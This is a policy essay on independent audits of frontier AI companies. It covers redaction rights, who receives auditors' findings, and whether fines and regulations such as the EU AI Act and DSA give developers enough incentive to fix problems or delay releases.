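Anthropic also dropped one of METR's planned checks midway through the project, before METR had reached a conclusion that could be redacted. The check would have examined how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR disclosed the change, so readers at least know that the question went unanswered. A company that controls access can prevent a finding from being made, so a right to redact would have made no difference here.

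METR disclosed two further pressures on its work. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It had described the same problem in May, but Anthropic now had far more material to withhold.

The case supports, but does not prove, the idea that confidentiality makes developers franker. Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, under terms that let Anthropic decide what the public would see. It might have shared nearly as much under stricter terms, but nobody has offered it such terms.

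### Who can cut what

The rights that companies have over METR's publications vary more than the single word "independent" suggests.

| Work | What the company could do | What protected readers |
|---|---|---|
| Report on OpenAI's GPT-5, 2025 | Review the report and redact parts of it | METR stated that the cuts had not affected its conclusions |
| *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | Withhold non-public facts, or leave silently | No company could block the report |
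| Summary on Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Edit METR's draft | METR had to agree to the final text |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | Redact anything non-public | METR could disclose the cuts and whether its findings depended on them |

Redactions can be harmless, as they were in the GPT-5 report. Sato listed them: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some background about an interim report. In September, by contrast, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its tests of Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic had the chance to edit it before publishing it with the model. METR labelled the arrangement clearly and signed off on the result, but a reader can't tell which sentences came from METR and which from Anthropic.

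Anthropic and OpenAI give their embedded evaluators fairly similar terms. METR's team at Anthropic can publish without a company veto. Anthropic can still require METR to remove "certain sensitive findings", according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). That sounds narrower than the power Anthropic had over the November assessment, which METR began two months before Anthropic announced the new arrangement. METR's first reports researched entirely under the October terms should show whether it is narrower in practice. Anthropic's other evaluators have more limited rights to publish.

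OpenAI's four embedded assessors also publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. Assessors can refuse to delay, but those who hope for broader access next time will find it hard to do so. Delay matters because a finding about a model loses much of its value once the company has moved on to the next one.

A rule that lets a company redact "non-public" material barely limits what it can cut, because nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public. A tighter rule would list the permitted reasons, such as a danger of misuse or a specific trade secret, and require the company to give one for each cut. METR (2026) did something similar in its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, when it read the unredacted version and judged Anthropic's cuts against four criteria. No independent party does the same for the cuts Anthropic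 makes to METR's reports.

### A full report for a few readers

Evaluators could give the complete findings to a small group and a summary to everyone else. Anthropic describes a similar arrangement with METR. It says it cannot publish everything because some information would help criminals or competitors, so it shows evaluators that information and has them share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. METR's assessment appeared three weeks after that announcement, with its conclusions unchanged but without most of its best evidence.

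The private part of such an arrangement depends on the evaluators keeping secrets. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Precautions like these make a developer's staff more willing to talk, without harming the public.

A financial auditor publishes a short opinion on a company's accounts and gives the directors a longer private report on the problems. Investors can rely on the opinion without seeing the ledgers because accountants largely agree on how to reach one. Cotra argues that AI evaluators have no such agreement. They have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could simply confirm or reject. Readers can therefore rely much less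 on a bare conclusion from an AI auditor than on one from an accountant, and they need to see more of the reasoning.

The full report has to go to people who can act on it. A company's board can overrule a manager who has ignored a warning, which makes it a good audience for feedback. But directors answer to the company's owners and may be as keen as the manager to keep the warning quiet.

Regulators don't have that conflict. Bank supervision, which Dario Amodei used as his model for embedded evaluators, shows how private reports to regulators can work. American bank examiners report their findings to the bank and to the agency that employs them, and the law keeps most of those findings secret. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve published that figure only after the failure.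 The examiners had found many of the right problems, but depositors and investors could not react to the warnings because they were secret.

Banks have a special reason for secrecy, since a published warning can start a run that destroys the bank. An AI developer's customers can't cause an overnight collapse like that, so there is less reason to hide that a serious finding exists, but more reason to hide the technical details, which a competitor or thief could use.

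The board that inspects American company auditors follows a compromise rule, publishing a defect only if the audit firm hasn't fixed it within 12 months. Under a similar rule, the engineer in the earlier example could tell the auditor about the monitoring gap, and the company could avoid publicity by closing it. Staying silent would be riskier if the auditor might find the gap anyway. Twelve months is too long for a frontier developer, and a few weeks might be enough for a fault in monitoring. The rule would also need an exception for lapses that have already endangered outsiders, who need to know about them even after the company has fixed the problem.

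Under California's SB 53, large developers already send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular, private summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. But the developers write these summaries themselves. If a developer had written in one that research had not yet doubled in speed, officials would have learned no more than the public did. Sending the office the auditor's unredacted report as well would let officials check whether the public summary was fair.

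Some people want elected politicians to see METR's full assessment. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic to find out what it knows. Legislators can demand answers that a company would not give a contractor it hired, but they can also quote a confidential document in a public hearing. A regulator with technical staff and secure premises would be a safer permanent recipient of the findings, and engineers would have less reason to worry about what it might disclose.

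## What follows from a bad finding, and whether it is enough

A regulator who receives an auditor's full report still has to act on it, and so do the company's board, customers and insurers. Whether their response gives the developer enough of an incentive depends on what the developer is being asked to do. A penalty large enough to make it accept an audit or fix what the auditor finds can be far too small to make it delay a valuable release.

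A company deciding whether to let auditors in compares the cost of refusing with the cost of the audit, including any damage from a bad report. Suppose an audit takes $1 million in fees and staff time, and the company estimates a one in five chance of a finding that would cost it $50 million. Its expected loss from accepting is $11 million, so it will refuse unless refusing would cost more.

Once the auditor has reported a fault, the chances of an audit, detection and a report no longer affect the company's decision to fix it. The company will fix the fault if the repair costs less than the further loss it expects from leaving the fault alone. Many repairs are cheap, so modest pressure may be enough. But a repair that causes a delay can cost hundreds of millions of dollars in lost sales, which also gives the company a much stronger motive to hide the fault from the auditor.

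### Accepting an audit

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Employers who use software to score or rank candidates must hire an independent auditor every year to compare how it treats people of different sexes and races. They must post the results online and tell applicants about the software.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The 267 employers with open jobs in New York City accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

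The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers software only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer judges for itself whether it does any of these. Two employers with identical software can therefore decide differently, and job seekers have no formal way to challenge either decision. The study calls this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the law required one. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

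Employers also had a good reason not to post their audits. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most about $550,000 a year for a single continuing violation. The law doesn't forbid biased software, but an employer that posts a bad result gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it under federal discrimination law, and a lawsuit could cost much more than the fine. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

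The published results look suspiciously good. Under a common rule of thumb, a hiring method deserves a closer look if it selects one group less than 80% as often as the most favoured group. Only nine of the 386 comparisons in the published audits fell below 80%, although people in the audit industry said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market do. Employers may have posted mainly the flattering audits, though the study can't prove it.

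The city agency responsible for the law waited for complaints, which few job seekers were in a position to make. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reviewed the agency's enforcement and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had looked at 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a post on a business technology site. The agency had received only two complaints. When the reviewers called the city's helpline to make one, operators sent only three of 12 calls to the right place. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

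Because the employer can decide that the law does not apply to it, the chance of an audit, *a* in the formula from the incentive argument, is close to zero. Making the fine ten times as large would therefore change little.

#### When the regulator decides who is covered

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, gives companies much less discretion. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must commission an independent audit every year and publish it. The European Commission decides which services qualify. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, reports that Amazon and Zalando challenged their inclusion in court and lost, but both have appealed. A company that breaks the Act can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

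Nearly every company has accepted the audits. All 19 services on the list in the first round published reports in late 2024. By December 2025, 23 of the 25 then on the list had published second-round reports, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). The exceptions were the marketplace Temu and the pornography site XNXX.

The contrast with New York suggests that companies accept audits when someone else decides which companies are covered and the penalty for refusing is large. It can't show which of these conditions matters more. The platforms are also few and well known, so a missing report is easy to notice.

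OpenAI became the one frontier developer under these rules in August 2026, when the Commission listed ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and it will have to accept yearly audits of that service. The Act mainly concerns what a service does to its users and to public life, including illegal content, harm to children and effects on elections. ChatGPT could therefore pass an audit under the Act without anyone examining the agents OpenAI runs on its own servers.

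### Fixing what the auditor finds

The best-known evidence that audits lead to repairs comes from software that labels a photographed face as male or female. In the 2018 *Gender Shades* audit, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii on photographs of members of parliament from six countries. All three products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men, and the researchers named the companies when they published the results. They had no inside access, so this was not a third-party audit in the sense used for frontier developers.

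*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in the first audit | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
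| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months. The new versions' error rates across everyone in the photographs were 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points lower.

The researchers chose which companies to name rather than selecting them at random, so the named companies may have differed from Amazon and Kairos in other ways, such as how much they were already spending on the problem. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos on these photographs before, so their products might have been improving just as quickly from a worse start. The named companies may have planned some of the updates anyway. They also knew how the researchers had tested them and could have tuned their software to do well on similar photographs.

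Even so, three companies made large improvements within months. The biggest were for the group the audit had highlighted, so publicity very likely contributed.

Companies may repair only what auditors measure. *Saving Face* (2020), a later study, tested face-analysis products on several tasks. Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps between groups on labelling gender, the one task on which researchers had publicly audited both of them. The study mentions that faulty face-analysis software had locked transgender Uber drivers out of their accounts. A better score for labelling gender would not necessarily have helped them.

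These repairs were also fairly easy to make. The companies could keep selling the old version while they built a better one, and customers had reason to prefer software that made fewer mistakes. OpenAI was in a similar position when, by its own account, it quickly fixed the security flaws that government testers found in ChatGPT Agent. We can't learn much from either case about repairs that would make a product less profitable.

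#### Two rounds of platform audits

The platform audits in Europe offer a broader test, because auditors check each service against dozens of legal obligations and return the next year. KPMG compared the two rounds and found that the share of negative verdicts on individual obligations fell from 11% to 6%, while the share of fully positive verdicts rose from 72% to 79%. But 19 of the 23 services in the second round still failed overall.

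KPMG carried out three of the first 19 audits itself, so it is not a neutral judge of this apparent progress. The figures also record auditors' opinions, which can change even if the platforms don't. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) reports that Wikipedia met all 77 obligations that applied to it in the first round. A year later it had the highest share of negative verdicts of any service. A difference in how its auditors worked is a more likely explanation than Wikipedia getting that much worse in a year.

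A pass can also mean very little. KPMG found no negative verdicts on recommender systems, the software that chooses what users see next, in the second round of audits. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) points out that in the first round, Ernst & Young declined to give any opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithms. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) examined the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. It recommends running simulated users through a platform to see what it shows them, which would catch problems that no written policy reveals.

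Auditors found some errors. When Zalando's auditor applied the company's own method to its internal data, the results did not match the figures Zalando had published. But some services have not fixed known faults. In 43% of second-round reports, auditors gave a negative verdict on whether the service promptly told people who had reported content what it had decided and how to challenge the decision.

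Pornhub is the clearest example of a bad audit failing to make a company fix something it does not want to fix. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, has found it non-compliant on protecting children two years in a row, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Pornhub has again refused to check the age of everyone who visits the site. It argues that age checks would endanger adults' privacy and drive people to less safe sites, which FTI did not accept. Pornhub would presumably also lose many visitors if it checked their ages.

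#### Where the penalties came from

A finding like this has consequences for the company only if the regulator acts on it. KPMG counted 58 formal requests for information from the Commission by January 2026, which had led to 15 investigations. Three had ended, two with binding promises to change and one with a fine. These cases grew out of the Commission's own questions, and there is little sign that the audits prompted them.

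The auditors disagreed with the Commission on important points. X's auditor concluded that the company gave researchers proper access to its public data, although the Commission had already accused X of failing to do so. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for that failure. In AliExpress's first audit, the auditor found no outright breach but gave no verdict on 19 obligations that the Commission was investigating. The Commission has since fined the company €550 million over sales of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit goods.

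Auditors often withheld judgement in this way. Ernst & Young gave no verdict on 14 provisions for Facebook, saying that the Commission might have evidence the firm had not seen. Holznagel argues that the law gives auditors no right to skip these provisions. FTI's audit of X showed that skipping them was also unnecessary. FTI examined X's assessment of its own risks while the Commission was investigating the same subject, and reported that it had seen no evidence that X had done the work robustly.

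When auditors stay silent on subjects a regulator is investigating, a bad finding seldom appears where it would harm the company most. A regulator of frontier developers could avoid this by requiring auditors to give a verdict on those subjects and send it to the investigators.

### Delaying a release

There is no comparable evidence on delays. METR's published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports came out after the models went on sale, and Europe's platform audits cover the previous year. Without a case in which an outside auditor's finding delayed a major AI model, the formula is the best available guide.

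A developer that cares only about money will delay if the delay costs less than *a* × *q* × *r* × *L*, the expected cost of releasing the model anyway. Suppose a delay would cost $500 million, the audit is certain to happen (*a* = 1), and the auditor has a 60% chance of seeing the problem (*q* = 0.6) and a 90% chance of reporting it if they see it (*r* = 0.9). The chance of a report is then 0.54, so the developer will delay only if the loss after a report (*L*) exceeds $500 million ÷ 0.54, or about $926 million.

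Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion. Multiplying by 0.54 gives an expected cost of $810 million, so the company should delay.

This calculation assumes that a bad report always leads to the largest possible fine. The company would release the model if it thought the chance of that fine was below about 62%, or if it expected the Commission to fine it less than about 1.9% of turnover. A developer with a turnover below about $31 billion could not be fined $926 million, even if a delay would cost it that much.

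Fines also arrive late. The Commission fined X two years after opening its investigation. If a fast-growing developer values money two years away at about 70% of money today, the $1.5 billion fine is worth $1.04 billion to it now, and the expected cost falls to about $560 million. If there is also a one in four chance that the company avoids the fine by promising to do better, the expected cost falls to about $420 million, which is low enough that the company releases the model.

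The Commission's power to restrict a model's sale in the EU, or to order the company to withdraw it, is stronger than its power to fine. If a company earned a fifth of its $50 billion annual turnover in Europe, three months without European sales would cost it $2.5 billion, and the loss would begin at once. Customers, insurers and investors could add to the loss if they reacted to the report, and Rozenshtein and Brundage discuss how all three could encourage audits. But this threat, like any heavier consequence, may make the developer's staff less frank with the auditor.

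A report also has to arrive in time. An auditor who finishes a month after the release can prompt a repair or a recall, but can no longer persuade the company to wait.

### What is binding in December 2026

The AI Act comes closest to making a delay worthwhile. Since August 2025, companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU have had to assess and reduce the serious risks those models pose and report serious incidents. In August 2026, the Commission gained powers to enforce these duties, including the power to examine a model or appoint independent experts to do so.

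But the AI Act does not require these developers to undergo a yearly outside audit, whereas the Digital Services Act requires one for large platforms. Hartmann and colleagues drew the same contrast for the AI Act's "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, for which the AI Act relies largely on companies assessing themselves.

A voluntary code of practice fills part of the gap for the most powerful models. Developers who sign it can use it to show compliance with the Act. They promise to have outside evaluators test these models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they can't find anyone qualified. They don't promise an audit of the company as a whole. Meta declined to sign when the code came out in 2025, but the Act still applies to the company.

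American penalties are much smaller. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a month's delay costs $500 million, a $1 million fine multiplied by 0.54 equals the cost of about 47 minutes' delay. These laws may still persuade companies to publish a document or report an incident, which costs them little, but neither law requires an independent audit. Illinois will require yearly audits of large developers, but only from 2028.

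The six companies in the White House accord have set themselves these dates:

| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over model safety | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
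| Try to have independent directors meet and check that it is keeping to the accord | End of January 2027 |

The last promise is weaker than the others, because in the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to" hold the meeting. The companies face no penalty for missing any of the dates, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on December 31 and release several models before the auditor reports on any of them.

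Mascellino reports that, under the accord, the board committee should receive the auditor's reports and make sure the company deals with the problems. That may be enough when repairs are cheap, but directors who answer to the company's owners are much less likely to insist on a costly delay. A company that openly broke its promise might also lose goodwill in Washington, but nobody can say how much that goodwill is worth.

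#### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress have made three major proposals, none of which is law. The newsletter Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws.

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to retain licensed auditors, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. Its auditors could therefore have to measure a company against its own promises. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. This would solve the timing problem, because the examination would have to come before the release. A company could no longer release a model early and pay the fine without openly defying the government.

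The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. Liability would raise *L* for the accidents that customers have least reason to care about. It would also mean that some safeguards save the developer more than they cost, because the developer would pay for more of the damage from an accident. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and several generations of models could appear in that time.

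### If competitors don't wait

The main objection to relying on any of these penalties is competition. A developer that holds back a model loses customers to rivals that don't, and some of those customers never return. If an audit made only the most careful developer wait, less careful ones could pull ahead, as Anthropic has warned, and the public might be no safer.

Competition can sometimes promote safety. IBM, Microsoft and Megvii appeared in the same published results, so each had a reason to avoid looking worse than the others. But this incentive depends on customers caring about the fault, and they seldom do when it endangers strangers.

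Supporters of compulsory audits reply that the same rules should cover every frontier developer. Suppose that $450 million of the $500 million cost of a delay comes from customers who switch to rivals, and the other $50 million from sales that the company would have made during the delay. If all the rivals have the same flaw and also have to wait, the delay costs only $50 million. Waiting is then worthwhile if the loss after a bad report exceeds about $93 million, roughly a tenth of the earlier figure.

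If only one company has the flaw, auditing every company doesn't reduce its disadvantage, because rivals whose models pass can release them. But this gives companies a reason to look for flaws early. Companies that had already dealt with the problem gain, and those that never checked lose their unfair advantage.

The platform audits suggest that a government can apply one set of rules to competitors from different countries. Nearly half the companies on the EU's list are not American, and the Chinese-owned TikTok and AliExpress publish audits as Facebook does. New York's law nominally covered every employer that used a certain kind of software, but each employer decided whether its own software counted. A threshold that outsiders can check, such as the number of users or the amount of computing power used to train a model, is harder to evade.

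Coverage by one government will still have gaps. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, but a developer could skip the European market if it expected a bad audit. The accord binds only the companies that signed it, none of which is Chinese. An agreement between the United States and China to hold developers to similar standards would close the largest gap, but each government would need a way to check that the other was enforcing it. Brundage and colleagues describe their highest assurance level with such an agreement in mind, but nobody can reach that level yet.

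A developer can also gain from a model without releasing it, by using it internally to speed up its research. A rule that delays only the public release leaves much of that advantage in place, and rivals who wait before using their own models internally will fall behind. To remove the advantage, governments would have to apply the same rules to internal use. Customers can't see a breach there, so regulators would depend heavily on auditors to find one.
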